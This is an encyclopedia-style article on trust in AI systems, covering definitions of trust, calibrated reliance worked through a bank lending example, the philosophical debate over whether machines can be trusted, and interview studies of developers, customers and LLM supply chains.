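# How developers and deployers of AI build and lose trust

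## What trust in an AI system means and who is asked for it

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of people and organisations to depend on AI systems, and on those who build and run them, when a failure would harm them. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers study it but define it differently. Trust is hard to define partly because several parties usually handle an AI system before it affects anyone.

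In one example of AI-assisted lending, a company trains a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from vast amounts of text. A software firm uses that model to build a product that reads loan applications and recommends whether to lend. A bank buys the product, and a loan officer there considers the recommendation and decides whether to approve the loan. The model maker and the software firm are developers because they build an AI model or a system around one. The bank is a deployer because it uses the system in its own business. The applicant, who doesn't use the software but is affected by the decision, is a decision subject.

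The software firm needs the model maker to have tested the model honestly and not to change its behaviour suddenly. The bank needs the firm's accuracy figures to hold for the bank's own customers. It also depends on the model maker, with which it may have no contract. The loan officer did not choose the product but may have to answer for a bad loan. Developers and deployers ask for trust, but they also have to trust those who use their systems. The model maker counts on the firm to keep to the permitted uses, and the bank counts on the officer to notice a recommendation that makes no sense.

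Each party stands to lose something different. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use credit scoring as their example. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. They speak of the applicant's trust only if she has a choice about the AI model. An applicant with no other bank to go to is vulnerable without having agreed to be, and it would be odd to say she trusts anybody.

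People may also trust the provider of an AI system without trusting the technology, or the reverse. A loan officer, for example, may think the software firm honest but its product useless for self-employed applicants. Siau and Wang (2018), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics*, point out that trust in either affects trust in the other. They also distinguish the initial trust people form before any first-hand experience from the continuous trust they maintain during use. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, divide the object of trust further, into the provider, the competence of the developers, the particular tool, its training data and the single output.

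### Definitions and grounds of trust

Most researchers start from a definition that comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party, the trustor, expects the second, the trustee, to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on this whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. Something must be at stake, so a bank that redid all of an AI product's assessments by hand would not need to trust the product. Trust is also specific to a task, so anyone who asks "do you trust them?" should add "to do what?". Because trust is only a willingness, the risk begins when the trustor acts on it.

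Being predictable is not enough to earn trust in this sense. If a boss punishes everyone who brings him bad news, employees can predict that he will punish them too, so they don't want to tell him.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea to machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation. Lee and See prefer the word "attitude" to distinguish trust from the intention to use a machine and from the use itself. For most practical purposes, the two definitions describe the same state of mind.

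Earlier authors had proposed as many as ten grounds for being willing to be vulnerable to someone, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within some domain, so a firm might trust a good analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trustor in particular, beyond any profit motive, such as a mentor shows by helping a junior colleague when nobody requires or rewards it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor accepts. A software firm gives its customers evidence of integrity if it promises to tell them about every serious fault and does so even in the week before they renew their contracts. A firm that consistently puts profit above all else also follows a principle, but few customers would credit it with integrity, because they don't accept that principle.

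A person can have two of these and lack the third. Mayer and colleagues imagine a highly skilled manager who is known to be honest but has no attachment to a certain employee. The employee might not tell this manager about her mistakes, since the manager might use the information to help the company at her expense. Goodwill without ability is no safer, because a kind but clueless mentor can do real damage to a career.

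A machine has no goodwill, so Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with terms that fit automation. Performance, which replaces ability, is what the automation does and how reliably. Process, which replaces integrity, is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose, which replaces benevolence, is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Ability carries over most easily, since a credit product has a hit rate in much the same sense as a human analyst does. Purpose concerns the designers' goodwill rather than the machine's, and users can judge it only if someone has told them what the designers intended.

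Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the psychological research in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They conclude that both performance and perceived morality drive trust in AI, and that their relative importance depends on the system. They cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones.

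### Trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

In everyday speech, people confuse trust with trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system or organisation deserve trust. To rely on something to behave in a certain way is to act on the supposition that it will. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) take this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. Acceptance is agreement to have the system, by buying it, installing it or consenting to its use.

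Trust, acceptance, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur alone. Suppose a lending product is bad. A loan officer who saw a polished demonstration may be willing to depend on it, although her bank turned it down and she has never used it, so she has only trust. A second bank shows only acceptance, because its managers bought and installed the product to please head office, but they think little of it and everybody ignores its recommendations. At a third bank, the officers opposed the purchase, still object to the product and believe its recommendations are poor, but a rule requires them to follow those recommendations, so on their part there is only reliance. If the product is instead excellent but no bank is willing to use it, it is only trustworthy.

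Mayer and colleagues observe that people often cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager backs the arrangement or because they have no alternative. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. In a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues discuss, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but AI advice changed their judgements about as much as human advice did. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust in a product, and survey answers about trust don't reliably predict what people will do with it.

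For a developer, the gap between trust and trustworthiness is the most important of these. Everett and colleagues write that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but cannot program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from what they happen to see. This can make a bad system look good or a good one look bad.

### Calibrated trust and the threshold for relying

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the trustee is for the task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for too much trust and "distrust" for too little. Overtrust leads to misuse. They cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as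 when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and their employers lost much of the benefit.

How much trust justifies relying on a system depends on the stakes. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and act if the trust is the greater. For a single decision a little arithmetic makes the comparison exact. Let *p* be the chance that an output is correct, *G* the gain from acting on a correct output and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and let doing without the system count as zero. Acting on outputs without checking them then brings, on average,

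*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is greater than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the product recommends loans. The bank earns 1 unit of interest if a borrower repays (*G* = 1) and loses 9 units of principal if the borrower defaults (*L* = 9), so the threshold is 90%. If the system's recommendations are right 85% of the time, the bank loses an average of 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.5 units per loan, so it should not rely on them unchecked. The same 85% would be enough in a task where an error loses no more than a success gains, because the threshold there is at most 50%.

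If an officer reviews each recommendation at a cost of *c*, catches every bad loan and never turns down a good one, the average result becomes 0.85 − *c*, so the system is worth having as long as a review costs less than 0.85 units. If she catches only two bad loans in three, the result drops to 0.40 − *c*, so whether the system is worth having depends heavily on her accuracy as well as the cost of review. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes a similar procedure, in which people first estimate from a model's observed behaviour how likely it is to do what they want, then weigh that estimate with the risks and consequences to decide how closely a human should stay involved.

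An average may also hide a useful pattern. Suppose that two thirds of the applicants the product recommends are salaried and the rest are self-employed, and that it is right about 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. Overall it is still right 85% of the time. But the bank earns half a unit per loan on salaried applicants, where the product clears the threshold, and loses two and a half units per loan on the self-employed. A bank that knows this can follow the product for the first group and send the second to an officer. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a model that does no better than a coin toss overall. Once users can tell which cases it tends to get right, they have grounds to trust it on those. Lee and See say that trust has specificity when it follows such differences between functions and situations.

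This calculation is crude, because nobody knows *p* exactly for loans not yet made, and an estimate from past loans may not hold in a recession. A more awkward problem for developers is that *G* and *L* depend on who is asked to rely on the system. Wrongly turning away a sound applicant loses the bank one customer but may leave the applicant without a house. A product can therefore meet the bank's threshold and fall well short of the applicant's, so no single accuracy figure will show whether both should rely on it.

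A user can trust a system the right amount for the wrong reason. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they give the example of an attractive user interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But her trust would stay the same if the model got worse. They suggest a test that consists roughly of measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The part of the trust that changes with the model is warranted. The rest may do no harm for years, until an update changes the model but not the interface.

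### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The discussion so far has treated the lending product as something people can trust. Mayer and colleagues might not have accepted this, because their definition covers only a trustee that the trustor sees as acting with volition. They note that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

Many philosophers think AI systems, like the weather, are not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument behind the phrase. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards whoever trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they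 cannot be trustworthy. On this view they cannot be untrustworthy either, because neither word applies to them.

Few people in this debate contest the second premise for present systems, so they mostly argue about the first. Its best-known defence comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes her description of trust as reliance on another's good will, "as distinct from their dependable habits". Russell Hardin held that to trust someone, you must believe that their interests include yours. Others say that trust differs from reliance because the trustor thinks the trustee *ought* to do something, not merely that it will. When a machine fails, its user is disappointed but not betrayed, as she would be by a person who broke her trust. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues conclude that trust should properly be placed in the designers, developers and deployers,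 who can answer for what they did.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that treating trust as a calculation about whether the trustee will perform leaves nothing to distinguish it from reliance. AI can be trusted in that sense, since people can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. A post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, adds a different test, based on the idea that trusting someone signals an expectation to which a trustworthy party responds. YouTube's algorithm fails this test because it does not give better recommendations when a viewer trusts it, whereas a hospital can respond through the people who work in it. By the same test, the bank, the software firm and the model maker can all properly be trusted, but the product that connects them cannot.

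Ryan's worry is partly the practical one that talk of trustworthy machines draws responsibility away from the people who build and use them. Everett and colleagues describe related evidence from a simulated drone-strike task, in which participants with AI assistance felt less responsible for the decision than those without it. This was an effect of the assistance, and it does not show that using the word "trust" makes people feel even less responsible.

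The most developed reply comes from Jacovi and Miller, who hold that all trust in AI is contractual. To trust a system is to believe that it will keep a stated or implied commitment, and to accept being vulnerable if it does not. The commitment might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of ethnic groups, and the system is trustworthy on that commitment if it is capable of keeping it. This kind of trust does not require the system to have goodwill. A loan officer could trust the product not to discriminate by race, distrust its figures for the self-employed, and be right about both. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that contractual trust is not always appropriate, because a user can believe that a system will keep a commitment when it is unable to.

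Jacovi and Miller call this trust rather than reliance because people attribute intentions to AI systems but not to a stool. This seems the weaker part of their case, since attributing an intention to a machine does not give it one. Everyday speech does not settle whether this is trust or reliance, either. Everett and colleagues report a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts the broad use of the word "trust" partly because it fits everyday language. Ryan accepts that people say they trust AI but considers that trust misplaced.

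Commitment is a more promising basis for trust, but somebody has to make the commitment. Both sides cite the same article by the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Jacovi and Miller draw on it for their idea of trust with commitment, while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites it for the claim that machines lack the commitments that trust requires. Jacovi and Miller also write that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. Their account therefore describes well what a loan officer expects of the product, but people still make the commitment, as the objectors wanted. Zanotti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They hold that trust in AI and trust between persons share a core but are distinct notions and should be kept separate.

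Suppose the lending product turns out to have been marking down applicants from one district for no good reason. On either view, the bank can measure whether the product does what its makers said it would, and rely on it less if it doesn't. The applicants have a complaint against the bank, the bank has one against the software firm, and the firm may have one against the model maker. Whether the bank, the firm or the model maker will admit the fault, repair it and compensate the people it harmed depends on their ability, benevolence and integrity, which no test of the model will reveal.

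## How developers and deployers describe trust

When asked what makes them trust a system, people in the AI industry often mention other people, such as the team that built it, the colleagues who already use it or the company that will have to put things right if it fails. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and some comes from researchers who joined the teams they were studying. The groups are small and the researchers mostly recruited participants through people they knew, so the studies are better at showing how trust works in particular cases than how common each pattern is.

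### The people around a system

For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and seven decision subjects. The practitioners worked for seven companies in Europe and Oceania, on products for fields such as medicine, finance and law. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services, and an AI system had played a part in each decision. None of the decision subjects had dealt with the practitioners' products.

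The interviewees said that relationships between people affect trust in a system. Three practitioners said that users who trust the team behind a system tend to trust the system too. One of them, a research manager, thought this trust was very strong while the team and the future users were designing the system together, before there was anything to test. Two practitioners said that users listen to other users. Decision subjects look to the people who use the system on them, and one job applicant wanted employers to at least say that they used such a system. A computer engineer thought people trusted Tesla's products because they liked Elon Musk, even if the products did them no good.

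Vereschak and colleagues conclude that these relationships seem to matter more than a system's technical characteristics, but their interviews cannot establish this because no participant ranked people against performance. Five practitioners spoke of trust in the team or in other users. Only two of the seven decision subjects described trust in users or developers, although five said that a certificate's worth depends on who issues it. The interviewers also asked practitioners about their strategy for establishing trust, which invites answers about what people do. Most importantly, both groups agreed that a system's performance and errors affect trust, but the researchers set these points of agreement aside to concentrate on the disagreements.

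Three practitioners thought it very important to tell clients how the team works, such as how it prepares data, but no decision subject mentioned this as a reason for trust. Practitioners disagreed on whether explaining individual recommendations helps. One decision subject thought that anyone with enough time to read such explanations would have made the decision without the system. Four of the seven decision subjects were engineers or software developers, so most applicants would probably find explanations even harder to use.

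The two groups also wanted to interact with systems for different reasons. Practitioners wanted users to be able to explore a system and ask it for more detail, while decision subjects wanted to dispute the decision. The loan applicant, for example, wanted to point out things the system had missed. A software firm that adds an explanation screen to a lending product may therefore help the loan officer without helping the applicant.

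### Building trustworthiness in and showing it to others

Developers have to make a system trustworthy and persuade outsiders that it is. Bruijne, Mols and Pridmore (2025), in *Transformations and Revelations*, call the first job "transformation" and the second "revelation". They studied their fellow partners in an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI during the first two years of its run from 2021 to 2024. They watched meetings, read 30 project documents and interviewed 22 people, mostly developers and researchers.

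Transformation begins with requirements, and the partners drew up 81 of them on matters such as privacy, security and transparency. One researcher wanted a clear set of principles that anyone could follow, but thought a product could be accountable or explainable without meeting all of them. A list like this has to be complete and consistent, because its gaps and contradictions may carry over into later systems.

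The second activity is collecting and preparing data. The partners wrote that their biggest challenge was gathering enough data that represented the problem properly. They often spoke of trade-offs, such as between privacy and security, or between a model's performance and how easily people can understand it. Bruijne and colleagues suspect that this habit leads developers to see conflicts where there may be none.

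Developers also have to fit new AI components into older software, or build them with existing tools, and the parts often don't work well together. A model that meets every requirement in the laboratory may lose some of its good properties once it depends on a ten-year-old database.

Sharing knowledge was easier. The partners came from different fields and understood words such as "transparency" and "resilience" differently, so they spent time agreeing on a vocabulary. One team had planned to work only on privacy but thought of adding sustainability after talking to the others.

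The last form of transformation is turning law into features of a system. The partners paid more attention to the law than their interviews suggested. Developers said it had little effect on research so far from the market, and one said his firm had nobody in charge of legal matters. But the partners had included the EU's data protection law in their requirements, and they regularly discussed the AI Act, then still a draft.

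Revelation consists of documenting how the team built the system, explaining its outputs, publicising the work, and pointing to the reputation of the organisations behind it. One developer wanted to record which model and data the team had used and each step in improving the system. Such a record would help others build on the system, but another developer warned that openness could make a system easier to attack. Explanations have to suit the audience. Some models are so complex that even their developers need a separate method to explain an output afterwards, and that explanation may not reflect what the model did.

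Activities that build publicity and reputation differ greatly in what they let an outsider check. One developer liked that many conferences now encourage authors to submit code and data with a paper, so that others can rerun the experiment. Anyone who does will notice if the results don't hold. A senior researcher said that EU funding adds a layer of trust, because a project has to beat many others to get it. Winning a grant is some evidence that the team is competent, but the EU chose the project before the team had built the system. If the system later got worse, trust based on the grant would stay the same, so that trust would not be warranted by Jacovi and Miller's test.

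Bruijne and colleagues studied developers, not the people whose trust the developers wanted, so they can report only what developers believe will earn trust. Their project was also mainly about explainability and transparency, which may be why both came up so often.

Some developers say they care about trustworthy AI mainly for reasons other than winning trust. In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked 34 practitioners why they cared about it, 23 in a survey and 11 in interviews. The participants agreed most on complying with the law and improving overall quality. They agreed least on keeping users, a reason that eight of them rejected. The researchers had looked for people who already knew the basics of trustworthy AI, so developers in general may care less about all of these reasons.

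### How colleagues come to trust a model

Before a model reaches a customer, its builders' colleagues have to accept it. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes how this happened at a large American e-commerce company, which the researchers call DeepNetwork. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, with the company's permission to study it, and the researchers collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

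In one project, two data scientists built models to predict which customers would cancel a paid service. About 30% of the customers flagged by the better model cancelled, compared with about 20% for the other model. A business analyst had expected 80% or 90%. The data scientists replied that customers cancel for many reasons that no dataset records, and that a poor prediction was better than none. They also began ranking customers by risk instead of labelling each one as likely or unlikely to cancel, and their director said openly that this was a way to play down the 30%.

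When the data scientists presented these results, the business analysts called them useful within minutes. The analysts had not looked at any individual customers, and the model's performance came up only once in an hour. They were persuaded by a list of the factors the model weighted most heavily, such as whether a customer had switched on the email feature. The list matched what they already believed about their customers.

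One factor that an analyst expected was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the business might already be attending to it, so it no longer had much effect on who left. That may have been true, but the list could then count as evidence for the model whether or not it matched the analysts' expectations. In another DeepNetwork project, however, business staff rejected a model because its results only confirmed what they already knew.

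The analysts agreed to a pilot test of the cancellation model, but in a second project the business team was unwilling to run even a pilot. That project concerned car loans for people with poor credit. A data scientist called Max had to predict whose credit score was above 500, the level at which lenders were likely to approve a loan. For many people he had only a range of scores, and he deleted everyone in the 476 to 525 range, which included the cutoff. Of the people his model then placed above 500, 76% did have scores above 500. The business team disliked the figures and did not understand how the model reached them.

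DeepNetwork therefore agreed to test a model that was correct for about 30% of the people it picked out and declined to test one that was correct for about 76%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and Max had removed the hardest cases. Two projects are too few to show whether the lack of an explanation, which the business team complained about, was decisive or whether the team simply expected a better result.

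The director of data science proposed "implicit trust" with "explicit verification". The business staff would accept a model without knowing why it gave one customer a higher score than another, then see whether it helped in a pilot. If it did not, he was willing to call it a failure. This is a reasonable way to handle a model that nobody can fully explain, since a pilot risks little and produces evidence about the model. But the staff would not run the pilot unless they already trusted the model a little, and they had no other good way to find out whether it deserved that trust.

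Colleagues also relied on one another's reputations. Business teams were more willing to believe results from senior analysts, and data scientists trusted datasets from business analysts more than those from data engineers. Data scientists could check a colleague's model by reproducing it, but the company documented its code much better than the choices behind it, such as which data to clean or discard. A colleague might therefore repeat a calculation without learning why Max had deleted the people near 500.

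Passi was there when people made these judgements, so he did not have to rely on their memories. But some business staff were reluctant to criticise the data scientists in front of him because he was a data scientist too. Passi and Jackson chose the two projects to illustrate particular tensions, though they say the patterns recurred in many other projects.

### Who trusts whom in the supply chain

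At DeepNetwork, the people who built a model belonged to the same group of companies as the people who were to use it. But a bank that buys a lending product built on another company's large language model (LLM) can't ask a colleague about the data. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people in 12 organisations about such arrangements. They first asked people about their work, its difficulties and who they depended on, without prompting them about trust.

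Two companies that supply LLM products employed 48 of the participants. Another 19 worked for nine customer organisations, including banks, an insurer and a pharmaceutical company. Of the remaining four, two worked at a data supplier and two were independent users. The findings therefore reflect suppliers' views much more than customers', and none of the participants develop the underlying foundation models. Some of the researchers worked for the same organisations as participants, or for related ones.

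Balayn and colleagues use "junction" to mean a point in the chain where somebody decides to make, release, adopt or challenge something. They found trust in both directions at these junctions, both within and between companies.

| Who trusts | Whom | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Customer organisation | Keep to agreed uses, add safeguards and train its staff |
| Customer organisation | Supplier | Explain the product's limitations and not train models on the customer's data |
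| Customer organisation | Its own staff | Avoid relying on the product too much, and report offensive outputs internally instead of on social media |
| Staff | Their employer | Keep to contracts and not punish whistleblowers |
| Employer | Its staff | Keep trade secrets |
| Staff | Colleagues in other teams | Choose a suitable model and find out what harm it could do |

Suppliers take a risk when they trust their customers. One supplier let customers try products early, when the products were more likely to go wrong. An employee there said the company had no time in test sessions to check that every tester knew the product's limits, so it trusted the customer to explain them. If the customer forgot, a tester might rely on a feature that didn't work yet, and the supplier's reputation would suffer too.

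People inside the supplier also have to trust a product before it reaches customers. An engineer at one supplier said his team had to convince the product manager of the quality of its work, and then a governance board had to approve any application with an AI component. Seven participants, at suppliers and customer organisations, mentioned people with this kind of power over deployment. Such people have reason to be careful. Sixteen participants said a bad output could damage the reputations of both supplier and customer, and seven worried about losing their own jobs if they were blamed.

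A product may clear these hurdles even if some people don't think it is trustworthy. Six employees said a supplier might release a product because it was more confident that the product would make money than that it was good. One AI governance officer wanted the company to do more than meet the legal minimum, but accepted that it had to release products quickly to survive. A customer therefore can't treat a release as proof of quality without knowing whether the supplier's board asked if the product was good or only if it was legal.

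### How trust carries over from older products

Customers who already buy a company's software bring their opinion of the company to its new AI products. An engineer at a supplier said customers trusted the company's older, more conventional AI, and this trust carried over to its generative features. An engineer at a customer organisation said he would not have felt comfortable with anything as new as the supplier's LLMs without a good relationship of many years. A consultant at a supplier thought its products succeeded largely because customers trusted the company rather than its AI.

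Some of this trust should carry over. Suppose a bank buys a lending product from the firm that has supplied its accounting software for ten years. The bank knows that the firm answers the phone, admits faults and keeps to its contracts, which is good evidence of how the firm will behave if the lending product fails. But ten years of correct accounts are poor evidence that the lending product can assess a self-employed applicant. Trust in a supplier's integrity and benevolence carries over much better than trust in its ability, because ability depends on the task. One product manager at a customer organisation saw this danger and wondered whether the right attitude to the supplier was "trust but verify".

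Two thirds of the customer organisations that Balayn and colleagues interviewed expressed distrust of LLM services. Those in highly regulated industries worried about errors and users' privacy. One consultant reported that customers saw the product's value but wanted proof that it worked before adopting it, and that they asked whether it would treat employees unfairly if they phrased a question unusually. One developer wanted to know whether the outputs were good and who would be in charge if something went wrong.

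A survey of developers who choose their own models suggests that a familiar name can matter much less to them. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) questioned 95 people who had used models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. Only 12.5% said it was critical that a model came from a known organisation, while 40.3% said this of its size, 37.5% of its documentation and 34.7% of its licence. Someone who downloads a model can quickly try it and delete it if it's no good. A bank that buys a service for several years depends more on the supplier's future conduct, so it makes sense for it to care more about who the supplier is. However, only about 5% of the people invited to the survey took part, and people may underestimate how much a famous name influences them.

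### What interviews can establish about causes

Trust in an older product led a customer to buy a new one only if the customer would have been less likely to buy it without that trust. An interview with the customer cannot show this. Suppose a supplier offers its new product to 20 old customers and five strangers, and eight of the old customers and two of the strangers buy it. A researcher who interviews only the buyers will find that eight of the ten were old customers, and may conclude that the relationship led them to buy. If the researcher also counted the companies that declined, they would find that 40% of each group bought the product, which gives no sign that the relationship had any effect.

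Two of the three people who described trust carrying over worked for suppliers, so they were explaining their customers' thinking, not their own. They may know their customers well, but they also have a motive to believe that years of good service mattered. Customers themselves may not know why they made a choice, or may give the reason that sounds most responsible.

Researchers then have to interpret what people say. When two members of Baldassarre's team independently coded the same transcripts, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but other readers might have settled them differently. This problem does not affect the closed survey questions, such as the one about reasons for caring.

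An experiment could test the effect of a supplier's reputation by offering comparable companies the same product, with the same test results, under either a well-known or an unknown name. Researchers would first need to know that reputation might matter, and interviews are good at finding such possibilities. Interviews can also disprove a general rule, because one well-documented exception is enough. Balayn and colleagues leave it to later research to measure how strongly each influence they found predicts misplaced trust or excessive reliance.

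### Why trust does not pass reliably down the chain

If a bank trusts a software firm and the firm trusts a model maker, the bank can trust the model on that basis only if the firm has good reasons for its trust and those reasons apply to what the bank wants to do. The firm may have tested the model on English applications, for example, while half of the bank's customers write in Spanish.

Real supply chains are longer than this. The chains Balayn and colleagues studied involved more than five organisations and at least 20 people, too many for anyone to assess them all. A company can see who made which decision only up to a certain point, which researchers call the "accountability horizon". According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, this problem affects both ends of the chain. A foundation-model developer may not have the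 data that application developers hold about real users, while the application developers may know little about how the model was designed. The review found relatively little research on these supply chains.

When nobody is sure who should do a job, each company may assume that another has done it. A product manager at a supplier admitted that there was "some inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line". As a result, nobody dealt with the problem. The risk grows as the supply chain gets longer. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of having done the checks that the others take for granted, the chance that all five have done them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A customer who looked only at the nearest company would therefore think the chain much safer than it is.

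Five product managers at customer organisations felt reassured because another organisation trusted the same service or its supplier, or used some LLM service. This was sensible if the other organisation had tested the service thoroughly, but if it too had been reassured by somebody else, five satisfied customers might provide no more evidence than one. One of these product managers trusted her employer to have investigated the model and believed it trusted the supplier, so she was two steps away from anyone who might have tested the model.

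Good reasons for trust can also go out of date. One AI researcher said that some product managers and customers did not know how often the parts of an LLM product changed, so they did not reconsider their trust after an update. Three developers who did know never trusted the product because of these changes. Distrust can also be mistaken. One customer worried about what the model might produce without realising that a separate filter could stop bad outputs before users saw them.

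Others share these difficulties with Balayn's participants. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records that organisations at an industry meeting in September 2025 said they struggled to choose outside models they could trust.

Since no customer can investigate everyone, Balayn and colleagues suggest that companies form well-informed trust in those they deal with directly and rely on them to judge companies further away. A bank would examine the software firm closely, including how it chose its model, but would not try to inspect the people who labelled the training data. This is practical, but it leaves the bank dependent on the firm's judgement. The bank should at least ask to see the firm's evidence about the model maker, because the firm's trust could be based on a month of tests or just on recognising the name.

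### Reliance without trust between companies

Companies sometimes depend on others they don't trust. Balayn and colleagues say this is mainly because a company has other interests that matter more to it or has no alternative. Their clearest examples are thirteen employees of suppliers who distrusted their employer because they thought its LLM products lacked ethics, but stayed because they needed their jobs.

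There is less evidence about buyers. Balayn and colleagues argue that competition pushes organisations to adopt AI systems they distrust, and that some suppliers are powerful because others depend on their infrastructure. But they do not describe a particular buyer that adopted a system it distrusted, and their participants did not talk directly about power. The argument is plausible mainly because it only requires a buyer to believe that doing without the product would be worse.

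The earlier calculation about lending treated doing without the product as free. Now suppose that it costs the bank *D* per loan, perhaps because customers go to a rival that gives them an answer the same day. The bank should use the product whenever

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*D*

which means that

*p* > (*L* − *D*) / (*G* + *L*).

With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 9, if doing without the product loses the bank 1 unit per loan, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. A product that is right 85% of the time still loses the bank half a unit per loan on average, but that is less than the bank would lose without it. The bank may therefore renew the contract even if it expects the product to do badly and the supplier to do nothing about it.

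To a supplier, a customer that stays because switching is difficult looks much like one that trusts the product. One practitioner interviewed by Vereschak and colleagues said that if people kept using a system and didn't complain much, he could assume that their trust was unbroken. A supplier that assumes this may lose a customer it thought was loyal when a competitor offers something better and switching becomes easier.

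A company that has to rely on a product it doesn't trust can still limit the damage. Balayn and colleagues suggest making the supplier responsible for testing and correcting the product after the customer starts using it. The customer then needs to trust the supplier to do this work, and whether the supplier does it is easier to check than whether a model will be right about every future case. The customer can also restrict what the product can do. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and government. They distinguish four ways organisations establish trust in software that involves generative AI: operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. Containment puts the safeguards in the surrounding system, so less depends on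 the model behaving well.

The organisations differed widely in how far their use of AI had outpaced their rules for it. In one national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies. An architect of driver-assistance systems, by contrast, was aiming for a failure rate of one in 100 million per hour. Bosch and colleagues propose that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its safeguards, because too much authority is dangerous and needless restrictions slow people down. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

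## The two stages: initial trust and continuous trust

Initial trust is the trust people have in a system before they have much experience of it, and continuous trust is the trust they have during use. This distinction is older than today's AI products and began with a puzzle about how people behave at work.

### Why strangers often start with high trust

*Initial trust formation in new organizational relationships* (McKnight, Cummings and Chervany, 1998) cites evidence that strangers can trust each other from the start. In one experiment, people often gave money to another participant without any reason to expect a return. In a survey, MBA students who had not known each other before reported high trust in one another. These findings conflict with the view, held by several theorists in the 1990s, that trust grows gradually, which implies that strangers should begin with little of it.

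Their explanation was that someone who knows nothing about a stranger still has other beliefs to draw on. Johansen, Selart and Grønhaug (2013), in *The effects of risk on initial trust formation*, summarise these as disposition, categories and institutions. Take a loan officer who trusts the bank's lawyer on her first day. She may be disposed to trust him because she thinks well of people in general. Her first impression may place him in the category of typical lawyers, whom she thinks are careful. She may also believe that the rules of his profession protect her if he is careless.

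The institutional part consists of two beliefs, which *Trust and its Impersonal Nature* (Kosonen, Blomqvist and Ellonen, 2008) defines. Situational normality is the belief that things are customary and in proper order. Structural assurance is the security people feel because of guarantees, safety nets and similar structures. For example, a buyer at a bank has situational normality if the software firm sends the usual contract and gives the usual demonstration. She has structural assurance if she believes the contract would make the firm pay for losses.

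A buyer can have one of these beliefs without the other. An odd product from an unknown firm may come with a full refund. A swindler makes everything look normal but offers no guarantee. Either belief can also be wrong. For example, the buyer may feel safe because of a clause that no court would enforce. A later section discusses how far contracts, audits and law deserve such confidence.

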